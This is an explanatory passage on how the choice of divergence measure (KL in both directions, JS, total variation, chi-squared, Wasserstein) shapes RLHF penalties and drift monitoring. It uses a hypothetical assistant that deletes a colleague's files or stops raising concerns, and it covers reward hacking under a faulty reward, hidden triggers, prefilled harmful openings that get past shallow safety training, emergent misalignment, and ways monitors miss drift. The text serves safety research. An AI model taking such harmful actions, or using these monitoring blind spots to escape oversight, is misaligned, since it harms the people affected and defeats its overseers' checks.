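# How the choice of divergence measure decides what counts as deviation in AI training and monitoring

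## What a divergence measures, worked through on one example

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and, for the measures in common use, positive otherwise. Most of these measures come from statistics and information theory. AI developers use them to hold a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, watch a deployed system for drift, check that an update hasn't changed behaviour, and pick out unusual inputs or outputs. Each of these jobs needs a reference, which is the model or data to compare against, and a rule for combining many differences in probability into a single number. There are many such rules, and a change that is large under one can be negligible under another.

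For a language model, the distribution is usually the one over its possible outputs. The model writes text in small pieces, called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, so for any prompt, every possible answer has a probability. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) sets out this calculation for a method that keeps a model from reproducing copyrighted text. Nobody can list all the answers, but people can sort them into categories. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) does this in a training method from Meta that samples a group of answers to one prompt, assigns each to a category, such as the language in which the model wrote out a mathematical solution, and counts the answers in each category. These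 counts miss any shift that stays within one category. Choosing which prompts and outputs to compare is separate from choosing the measure.

Much of the practical interest in divergences comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model against a reward learned from people's preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers start by training a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to turn those preferences into a score. Finally they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model that moves too far in pursuit of it can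 degenerate: Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers. Developers therefore keep a fixed copy of an earlier model, usually the one that came out of instruction training, as the reference, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training maximises

average reward − β × D(trained model, reference)

where D is a divergence and β, the penalty strength, sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Most implementations as of 2026 use one particular divergence for D, the reverse KL. Nothing in the formula requires this, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse the same objective with a whole family of divergences in its place.

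### Seven measures

The trained model gives an output y probability p(y), and the reference gives it probability q(y). The ratio p(y)/q(y) is above 1 for outputs training has made more common and below 1 for outputs it has made rarer.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average logarithm of such a ratio. The average can run over the outputs of either model, which gives two different measures:

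Reverse KL = KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

Forward KL = KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Reverse KL can be interpreted as the average strength of the evidence, per output from the trained model, that the trained model rather than the reference wrote it. Forward KL is the same quantity with the two models swapped. Practitioners often say "KL distance", which Lambert calls colloquial because KL lacks the formal properties of a distance. A distance must be the same from A to B as from B to A, but forward and reverse KL can differ by a factor of several hundred or more.

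The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) removes the asymmetry by comparing both models with their even mixture, m(y) = ½p(y) + ½q(y):

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It gives the same value in either direction and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

Total variation uses differences where KL uses ratios:

Total variation = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of outputs, so a total variation of 0.02 means that the frequency of any behaviour, however defined, differs by at most two percentage points between them. *LK Losses* (2026) relies on another concrete meaning, which comes from speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. A small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them,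 and the acceptance rate is exactly 1 minus the total variation between the two.

The chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides by the reference probability:

Chi-squared = Σ [p(y) − q(y)]²/q(y) = Σ p(y)·[p(y)/q(y)] − 1

The right-hand form of chi-squared is easier to interpret. It is the average probability ratio over outputs of the trained model, minus 1. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the same outputs.

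All of the measures so far belong to one family, the f-divergences, which *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) traces to Ali and Silvey and to Csiszár. Each has the form

D = Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y))

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The members differ only in f, which fixes how much a given ratio contributes per unit of reference probability.

Maximum divergence also depends only on the ratios, but it takes the largest one where an f-divergence takes an average:

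Maximum divergence = ln max [p(y)/q(y)]

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give its name in one branch of statistics as the worst-case regret.

Wasserstein distance needs an extra ingredient, a cost c(a, b) for moving one unit of probability from outcome a to outcome b. A transport plan γ(a, b) lists how much probability goes from each a to each b, and it must start from the reference and end at the trained model. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

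Wasserstein = min over γ of Σ γ(a, b) c(a, b)

None of the other six measures can take into account that two answers mean nearly the same thing. This one does so through its cost function, which someone has to choose.

Papers define total variation and JS with different constants, so a threshold carried from one paper to another may be off by a factor of two. Van Erven and Harremoës omit the ½ in total variation, Wu and colleagues omit it in JS, and *f-divergence Inequalities* omits both.

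### Four outcomes and three changed models

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to tidy up a shared folder, and the possible responses fall into four kinds. The assistant may do the job and report it in plain words, do the job and report it in other words, raise a concern, such as that some of the files seem to be in use, or take a harmful action, such as deleting a colleague's work. The probabilities below are invented. Each of the three changed models departs from the reference in one way.

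| Output | Reference | Rare harm | Lost concern | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.60 | 0.599001 | 0.699899 | 0.30 |
| Same answer reworded | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Raises a concern | 0.099999 | 0.099999 | 0.0001 | 0.099999 |
| Harmful action | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Over a million requests, the reference takes the harmful action about once and the "rare harm" model takes it about a thousand times. The reference raises concerns about once in ten requests, and the "lost concern" model does so about once in ten thousand. The "rewording" model differs from the reference only in its most common phrasing. Most people would worry about "rare harm" and "lost concern" but not about "rewording".

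The measures give the following values. For Wasserstein distance, the plain and reworded answers are 0.1 apart, and any other two answers are 1 apart.

| Measure | Rare harm | Lost concern | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0059 | 0.107 | 0.208 |
| Forward KL | 0.00099 | 0.598 | 0.208 |
| JS | 0.00034 | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Chi-squared | 0.998 | 0.116 | 0.450 |
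| Maximum divergence | 6.91 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.030 |

Take the reverse KL of "rare harm". The reworded answer and the concern keep their probabilities, so their ratios are 1 and their logarithms zero. Two terms remain:

Plain answer: 0.599001 × ln(0.599001/0.60) = −0.0010

Harmful action: 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) = 0.001 × 6.908 = 0.0069

The sum is 0.0059. A single term can be negative, as the one for the plain answer is, but the total never is.

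The forward KL of "lost concern" puts the reference first and averages over its outputs:

Plain answer: 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.699899) = −0.0924

Raises a concern: 0.099999 × ln(0.099999/0.0001) = 0.099999 × 6.908 = 0.6908

The sum is 0.598. Both calculations contain the same logarithm, 6.908, because both models changed the probability of one outcome by a factor of a thousand. The reverse KL of "rare harm" multiplies it by 0.001, the new probability of the harmful action, while the forward KL of "lost concern" multiplies it by 0.1, the old probability of raising a concern. This difference in multipliers accounts for nearly all of the hundredfold gap between the two results.

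### Why the rankings differ

Figures in different rows are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Each of the three changes ranks first under at least one measure. "Rewording" ranks first and "rare harm" last under reverse KL, JS and total variation. "Lost concern" ranks first under forward KL and Wasserstein distance. Under chi-squared and maximum divergence, the order is "rare harm", "rewording", "lost concern".

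For the f-divergences, the function f explains the order. *f-divergence Inequalities* notes that adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1. Every f can therefore be written so that no term of the divergence is negative. An output with reference probability q whose probability changes by a factor t then contributes q × f(t).

| Measure | f(t) | t = 1,000 | t = 2 | t = 0.001 | t = 0 |
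|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t ln t − t + 1 | 5,909 | 0.386 | 0.992 | 1 |
| Forward KL | t − 1 − ln t | 992 | 0.307 | 5.91 | infinite |
| JS | ½[t ln t − (1 + t) ln((1 + t)/2)] | 343 | 0.085 | 0.343 | 0.347 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 499.5 | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 998,001 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 |

The probability of the harmful action starts at one in a million and rises a thousandfold. Multiplying the figures in the column for t = 1,000 by 0.000001 gives almost exactly the "rare harm" results: 0.0059 for reverse KL, 0.00099 for forward KL and 0.998 for chi-squared. (For total variation, the fall in the plain answer's probability adds an equal amount.) Chi-squared is much larger because it grows with the square of the ratio, and a thousand squared is a million, which offsets the one-in-a-million starting probability. Reverse KL grows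 only a little faster than the ratio. Forward KL, JS and total variation grow at most in proportion to it, so a large rise in a very rare event adds little more to them than the event's final probability.

If the reference instead takes the harmful action once in a billion requests, while the changed model still takes it once in a thousand, total variation, JS and forward KL barely change. Reverse KL rises from 0.0059 to 0.0128, and chi-squared rises from about 1 to about 1,000.

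The scores for "lost concern" depend on the other end of the table. The concern had a reference probability of 0.1 and fell by a factor of a thousand, which contributes about 0.1 × 5.91 = 0.59 to forward KL and about 0.1 × 0.992 = 0.099 to reverse KL. The forward contribution grows without limit as the concern becomes rarer, because the logarithm is unbounded. The reverse contribution is already close to its ceiling of 0.1, since f(0) = 1. Chi-squared has the same ceiling, which is why it gives "lost concern" the lowest score of the three cases even though it responds so strongly to "rare harm".

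"Rewording" doubles one probability and halves another, and the two outputs affected make up nine tenths of the total probability. Total variation depends only on how much probability moves, which is 0.30 here, against 0.10 and 0.001 in the other two models. JS gives the same order because it limits the effect of large ratios. It compares each of two models with their equal mixture, and neither model can give an output more than twice the mixture's probability. The thousandfold rise in the harmful action therefore contributes a logarithm of ln 1.998, about 0.69, instead of ln 1,000. The two KLs are equal for "rewording", at 0.3 × ln 2, but only because the model swaps two probabilities, which makes the sum the same in both directions.

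Maximum divergence is the simplest to follow. The largest ratios are 1,000, 1.17 and 2, and the row in the table lists their logarithms. In "lost concern", 1.17 is the ratio for the plain answer, which gained the probability that the concern lost. The near-disappearance of the concern affects the result only through that gain.

Wasserstein distance equals total variation when every move costs 1, so the two agree on "rare harm" and "lost concern". The discount for "rewording" reduces its distance to 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03, which puts it below "lost concern", where most people would want it. "Rare harm" stays at the bottom, because moving a thousandth of the probability at a cost of 1 gives a distance of only 0.001. Raising the cost of moves into harmful actions to 1,000 would put "rare harm" on top, but then whoever set the cost would have decided the ranking.

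Van Erven and Harremoës study the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order that connects reverse KL, chi-squared and maximum divergence. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is KL, at order 2 it is the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared, and at infinite order it is maximum divergence. The value never falls as the order rises, because a higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. For "lost concern" the values at these orders are close together, at 0.107, 0.110 and 0.154, but for "rare harm" they are 0.0059, 0.69 and 6.91. Such a wide spread is a sign that the change sits in a small part of the distribution, which a reader would miss if only KL were reported.

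A maximum divergence of k nats guarantees that no set of outputs is more than e^k times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves a similar bound from KL, but only if the log-ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ, which is then added to the bound. That condition is awkward for "Rare harm", where the log-ratio is roughly zero for 99.9 percent of outputs and 6.9 for the rest, and the average of 0.0059 matches neither value. The harmful action would fall entirely within a δ of 0.001, so the bound would allow the increase that took place.

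KL does give an unconditional guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 × (total variation)². A reverse KL of 0.0059 implies a total variation of at most 0.054, so no behaviour can have become more common by more than 5.4 percentage points. That bound may be good enough for an everyday behaviour, but it guarantees almost nothing about an action that the reference takes once in a million requests.

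Real models show the same disagreement between measures. In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) looked for the sampling temperature at which a copy of the language model Qwen3-4B, compressed to three bits per weight, best matches the original. (Raising the temperature spreads probability over more tokens.) At most steps the copy still ranks the original's most likely token first. The small share of steps where another token comes first accounts for most of the divergence under every measure they tried. Forward KL is very large at these steps because the copy gives little probability to a token that is likely under the original, so minimising it leads to a higher temperature. Minimising reverse KL leads to a lower one, because raising the temperature puts probability on tokens that are very unlikely under the original. JS gives a temperature between the two, near the one the user asked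 for. The models and data were the same throughout, but the direction of the correction depended on the measure.

### When an outcome has zero probability

The gap between measures can become infinite when an output's probability falls to zero. Suppose the "lost concern" model stops raising concerns altogether, and the remaining 0.0001 of probability moves to the plain answer. Forward KL jumps from 0.598 to infinity, because the reference still produces an output that the changed model cannot. Reverse KL rises from 0.107 to 0.108. The other measures change about as little, and maximum divergence has no term for the vanished output.

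Now suppose the reference never takes the harmful action, but the trained model sometimes does. Reverse KL, chi-squared and maximum divergence are all infinite, whether the trained model takes it once in a thousand requests or once in a trillion. Forward KL stays finite, with the action contributing 1 per unit of new probability, compared with 0.5 for total variation and 0.347 for JS. Wasserstein distance contains no ratio, so a zero has no special effect on it, and the action's contribution is still the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. When two models have no outputs in common, total variation reaches its maximum of 1 and JS its maximum of ln 2, so neither reflects how similar the two models' outputs are.

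Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, because they normally compute token probabilities with the softmax function, whose outputs are always positive. He and colleagues rely on this when they assume that both of their models can produce the same tokens. However, sampling settings can introduce zeros. A common one, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens up to a cumulative share such as 0.95 and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If one model keeps a token that the other cuts, the KL divergence in one direction becomes infinite. Athmaram and colleagues avoid this by mixing a uniform distribution, with a weight of 0.0001, into both distributions. Kulkarni and colleagues smooth their target distribution for the same reason when it assigns zero probability to some categories. They find that training on JS also needs smoothing, because the reward signal they derive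 from it is unbounded even though JS itself is bounded.

Smoothing can decide the result when there are only a handful of categories. Spread over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a weight of 0.0001 adds less than a billionth to each token's probability, which makes almost no difference. Spread over the four outcomes of the example, the same weight adds 0.000025 to each, which is 25 times the reference probability of the harmful action. In "rare harm", the probability of that action then rises by a factor of 39 instead of 1,000. Reverse KL falls from 0.0059 to 0.0028. Chi-squared falls from 0.998 to 0.038, which moves "rare harm" from first place to last under that measure, even though neither model has changed.

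## Choosing which distributions to compare

The four outcomes in the folder example reflect a choice to count plain and reworded answers separately and to treat every harmful action as one kind. A divergence depends only on the distributions being compared. For a language model, a developer can compare distributions over next tokens, whole answers, the states an agent reaches during a task, the scores a classifier gives to the outputs, or activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally. The developer also has to pick the prompts and decide whether the reference stays the same over time. Even with the same formula, the same change to a model can produce a large divergence under some of these choices and zero under others.

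### From tokens to whole answers

Training code usually works token by token. For KL, an exact rule connects the token values to the value for the whole answer. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this chain rule, which for reverse KL reads

KL(p‖q) over answers = Σₜ average of KL(next token under p ‖ next token under q)

where the sum runs over positions t, and the average at each position runs over openings written by the trained model. Since token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio for the answer is a sum of token log-ratios, and averaging that sum term by term gives the rule. The openings must come from whichever model stands first in the KL. For forward KL that is the reference.

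If each token of a 500-token answer contributes 0.01 nats, the whole answer contributes 5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.01 nats per token means that no token's probability has moved by more than about 7 percentage points, but 5 nats means that a typical answer from the trained model is about 150 times as probable under that model as under the reference. *VeriCache* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to compressing a model's stored intermediate results to speed up text generation. If the average error per token stays above some positive minimum, the total error grows at least in proportion to the length of the output.

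Many implementations divide the total KL by the number of tokens, so the average doesn't reflect the length of the response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) derives a limit on how much the variety of a model's answers can differ from that of a target, but the limit is uninformative once the total KL passes one nat. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, that happens after 100 tokens.

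The average also hides where the change is. A 500-token answer with 5 nats at one token and none at the others still averages 0.01 nats per token. Five nats at one token can turn a continuation that the reference picks seven times in a thousand into one that the trained model always picks, and that token may determine whether the model refuses or complies. For "rare harm", a reverse KL of 0.0059 nats spread over 500 tokens is 0.000012 nats per token, which few people would notice on a training chart.

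Other measures do not add up this way. If every token in a 500-token answer has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 whatever came before it, the values compound to 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144, for the whole answer. For total variation, the sum is only an upper limit. At 0.01 per token the sum is 5, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. A per-token budget therefore translates directly into a budget for whole answers only under KL.

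### Where in an answer the change sits

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement of KL by token position. The researchers had a model without working safeguards write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions at each token of those answers. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. When the researchers started the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. When they started the safety-trained models' answers with a few harmful tokens, the rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

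These measurements used openings that the safety-trained models would almost never write. A reverse KL over the models' own answers would have covered mostly refusals and given almost no weight to the positions after these openings. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest that the weakness itself arises because reinforcement learning scores the answers a model produces, so a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening.

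Later methods try to extend the change further into the answer, and their developers use KL by position as evidence of success. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports KL spread evenly over all positions. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, produces KL that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before a token that determines whether it answers. The KL is spread over the assessment, peaks near that token and then falls.

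A high KL late in an answer means that the model has changed there, but the change may have nothing to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) took the tokens on which a model and its safer teacher disagreed and sorted them by their role in the text. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0 percent of these tokens and 48.3 percent of the KL, so about half of the divergence came from function words and style. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies its KL penalty only to tokens that matter for safety, which leaves the rest of the answer free to change during fine-tuning.

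### States, scores and activations

An agent acts over many steps, and small differences at each step can add up to a large difference in where it ends up. Suppose the assistant works through the shared folder in 100 steps. At each step, the reference opens a private file with probability 0.001 and the trained model with probability 0.01. The reverse KL per step is only 0.014 nats, but the reference opens at least one private file in about 10 percent of runs and the trained model in about 63 percent. The occupancy measure reflects such differences because it records how often a model reaches each state and takes each action over a whole episode. The glucose-control experiment under "Choosing a penalty when the reward is wrong" compares the per-step and occupancy-measure approaches.

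Classifier scores have the opposite effect because they discard information. The data-processing inequality says that processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states it for KL, but it holds for every f-divergence. When a classifier gives two outcomes the same score, their probabilities add, and the merged outcome's probability ratio is the average of the two original ratios, weighted by reference probability. Because f is convex, its value at that average is at most the weighted average of its values at the original ratios, so merging the outcomes cannot increase the divergence.

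The loss is sometimes welcome. A classifier that gives plain and reworded answers the same score reduces every f-divergence for "rewording" to zero, because their combined probability is 0.90 before and after the change. But a classifier that checks only whether the assistant did the job puts raising a concern and taking a harmful action in the same class, "not done".

| "Rare harm" | Four outcomes | Done or not done |
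|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0059 | 0.0000055 |
| Chi-squared | 0.998 | 0.000011 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.001 |

This classifier groups the harmful action, whose probability rose a thousandfold, into a class whose probability rises by 1 percent, so the measures that depend on large ratios lose almost all of their value. Total variation stays the same, because it falls only when a merger combines an outcome that became more likely with one that became less likely. The forward KL for "Lost concern" also changes little, from 0.598 to 0.595.

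A divergence between scores is therefore only a lower bound on the divergence between outputs. Even a value of zero doesn't rule out changes to the outputs that leave the distribution of scores the same. The same limit applies to audits that compare models by behaviour score, discussed in "Testing whether two versions of a model behave alike". The lower bound doesn't hold for Wasserstein distance, because a scoring scale can stretch distances as well as shrink them.

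Activations can move when behaviour does not. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four small models on mathematics and programming and tested them along the way. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence), got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving away from where they started. The reverse can also happen. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, estimate drift by passing the trained model's final activations through the reference's output layer. This puts different training methods on the same scale, but a change confined to the output layer would read as zero. (Distances between activations return under "Flagging single unusual inputs and outputs".)

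### What averaging over prompts hides

Nearly every reported KL is also an average over prompts. Suppose a model changes by 20 nats on one prompt in 100,000 and not at all on the others. On that prompt, the model might now always give an answer that the reference would give about twice in a billion tries, but the average KL is only 20/100,000 = 0.0002 nats. A hidden trigger phrase would produce this pattern, and no divergence can detect the change if the test prompts don't include the trigger.

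In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) choose fine-tuning data to limit forward KL on prompts where behaviour should stay the same. They use Pinsker's inequality to limit the rise in the probability of any undesirable outputs, averaged over those prompts. A KL of 0.0002 nats gives a limit of one percentage point, which would still allow a complete change on one prompt in a hundred. This calculation requires the KL of whole answers. If 0.0002 is a per-token average over 500-token answers, the total is 0.1 nats and the limit is 22 percentage points.

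Drift on one set of prompts can still help predict changes on another. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forward KL on a new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot of its old tasks, with an R² of 0.96. But forgetting is a broad loss of ability, and a narrow change in behaviour may not follow the same pattern.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

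In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. An obvious remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original. Several groups have since tested this on different prompts and with different ideas of what the model should learn.

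In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice to test whether a model could learn to give bad advice on medicine while behaving well everywhere else. They computed the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful and harmless answers, so it did not act directly on the medical answers. Of the seven methods they compared, this penalty and a method based on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs. Mixing the same examples into the training data improved general behaviour only when the researchers gave them extra weight, which made the model learn the medical task less well.

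In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) computed the KL divergence on the narrow training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad examples from one of four fields, with a penalty strength of 0.1, and used another model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
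|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 percent of the misalignment on general questions in all four fields, although each figure comes from a single training run. The last two columns are a proxy for how well the model learned from its training data, and the penalty reduced that too. On a harmless task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators, models got 30 to 38 percent of answers right without the penalty and 0 to 1 percent with it. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model started with little ability. How much the penalty impairs learning seems to depend on how directly the new task contradicts the reference. A penalty on the distance between activations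 had almost no effect on misalignment. Adding 5 percent of carefully selected safe examples worked better overall than the KL penalty, because the model still learned its task.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, argue that tests like these overstate how well KL penalties work, because any method that blocks generalisation will look good when the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one is broad. They built nine setups in which both behaviours were expected to generalise. In one, they trained a model on dangerous sports advice written in French, aiming for it to speak French everywhere without becoming misaligned. They applied the KL penalty to neutral examples, using 1,000 in all but one setup. It performed worst overall among the established methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each setup. A KL penalty on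 general prompts penalises the spread of French as readily as the spread of misalignment.

When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, it again undid improvements as well as damage. Raising the penalty strength from 0 to 0.5 cut the average shift in their alignment scores from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the strongest KL penalty lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55 to 3.57 percent but reduced task accuracy by 12.3 points. A penalty only on drift along the internal direction associated with the bad trait lowered the rate to 6.45 percent without reducing accuracy.

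The technique is already in commercial use. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that its developers fine-tuned with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 towards the starting model. They say the penalty preserves general capabilities. They also say it is reasonable to expect the penalty to limit drift in refusals, but that they have not tested this rigorously.

Whichever prompts the penalty uses, good behaviour on general questions may not extend to prompts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested other remedies, including diluting bad data with good. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of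 its answers were misaligned. A KL divergence measured only on the standard questions would leave out the prompts that produce misaligned answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that how close a prompt is to the training data, measured in activations, strongly predicts how badly a model behaves on it. Closeness also mattered for preventing bad behavior in a second experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. Training on problems about greatest common divisors made a model sycophantic, and only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. Both results suggest that a general set of prompts is poorly suited to detecting this kind of change, and that developers should also include prompts close to the fine-tuning data.

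### Fixed and rolling references

A developer can keep the reference fixed or replace it with more recent versions over time. Lambert notes that in RLHF, an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can replace the instruction-trained model as the reference. Similarly, monitoring can compare this month's distribution with the one at launch or with last month's.

Suppose a score follows a bell curve whose mean moves by 0.3 standard deviations a month while its spread stays the same. The KL divergence between two such curves is d²/2, where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations. Comparing each month with the previous one (a rolling reference) always gives 0.3²/2 = 0.045 nats. Comparing each month with the starting distribution (a fixed reference) gives 0.6²/2 = 0.18 nats after two months and 3.6²/2 = 6.48 nats after a year. An alarm set at 0.1 nats would go off in the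 second month with the fixed reference but never with the rolling one.

Adding up the twelve monthly KL readings doesn't help much, because they total only 0.54 nats. KL grows with the square of a small change, so splitting a change into twelve steps divides the total by twelve. Yuan et al. and Jung et al. both derive the same square law for small changes to a model's parameters. The effect also matters in training, where a developer who resets the reference after every small step penalizes the model far less for the same overall change. Total variation avoids this problem because it is a true distance, so the readings for the steps can never sum to less than the reading for the whole. In the example, the monthly values of 0.12 sum to 1.43, and the value for the year is 0.93.

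Yuan and colleagues choose a fixed reference for another reason. Measuring drift from a common starting point lets them compare different ways of training the same model. But a fixed reference becomes less useful for spotting sudden changes as ordinary drift builds up. If the score in the example jumps back by one standard deviation at the end of the year, the divergence from the rolling reference rises to 0.5 nats, eleven times its usual value. The divergence from the fixed reference falls from 6.48 to 3.38 nats, which looks like an improvement.

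## The two directions of KL as a training penalty

A developer who uses a KL penalty has to decide which model comes first in the formula. For a given reward and penalty strength, each direction has one best model, the one that training would reach if it worked perfectly. Comparing the two shows which changes each penalty allows. (The best models under JS and chi-squared penalties come up in "Choosing a penalty when the reward is wrong".)

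### The best model under reverse KL

For a single prompt, training with a reverse-KL penalty maximises

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

where R(y) is the reward for output y. To find the best p, define a new distribution

g(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities in g add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln[g(y)/q(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this in place of R(y) in the objective makes the reference cancel out and leaves

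β ln Z − β KL(p‖g)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL is zero only when p equals g, so g is the best model. It multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(R/β) and then rescales. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies this proof to a model that generates images and derives a formula for the trained model's success rate. If a correct output earns 1, any other output earns 0, and the reference succeeds with probability s, the best model succeeds with probability

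s e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s e^(1/β))

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the formula for g an influential Bayesian interpretation. They treat the reference as a prior belief about what a good output looks like, exp(R/β) as the evidence that the reward provides, and g as the posterior, the belief after taking the evidence into account. One unit of reward counts as 1/β nats of evidence. They also point out that without a penalty, the best model produces only the highest-scoring outputs, which they call distribution collapse. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

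The Bayesian reading separates two ways training can go wrong: the target g may be bad, or training may fail to reach it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that approaching a target distribution matters more than maximising reward. They cite a method that gets comparable results by minimising forward KL from a similar target, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They admit that their account gives little help with choosing β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates the result and adds that the common training algorithms only approximate this objective. The Bayesian reading also assumes that the reward is sound evidence, so when the reward is faulty, g is a correct update on bad evidence.

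### The best model under forward KL

With a forward-KL penalty, training maximises

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

At the best p, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so the derivative of the objective must be the same for every output. The derivative is R(y) + β q(y)/p(y). Setting it equal to a constant λ and solving for p gives

p(y) = β q(y) / (λ − R(y))

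The constant λ has to be larger than the highest reward and make the probabilities add up to 1. Their sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero as λ rises, so exactly one value works, though it usually has to be found numerically. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this formula and stress that it belongs to a different family of distributions from g, with reward entering through a fraction instead of an exponential.

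### Both formulas on the shared-folder example

Suppose the reward measures how much disk space the assistant frees. Deleting a colleague's work earns 1 and the other three responses earn 0. The reference takes this harmful action once in a million requests.

Under reverse KL with β = 0.1, the harmful action's weight is 0.000001 × e^10 = 0.0220, and the other outputs keep a combined weight of 0.999999. The harmful share is 0.0220/1.0220, or 2.2 percent. Halving β to 0.05 raises the multiplier from e^10 (about 22,000) to e^20 (about 485 million), and the harmful share becomes 485.2/486.2, or 99.8 percent.

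Under forward KL with β = 0.1, λ has to satisfy

0.1 × 0.000001/(λ − 1) + 0.1 × 0.999999/λ = 1

The solution is about 1.00000011. The three harmless outputs then have a combined probability of 0.1, and the harmful action has a probability of 0.9. At β = 0.05, the harmful action has a probability of 0.95.

The table also includes a second faulty reward, which gives 0 for raising a concern and 1 for everything else. The reference raises a concern in 10 percent of requests.

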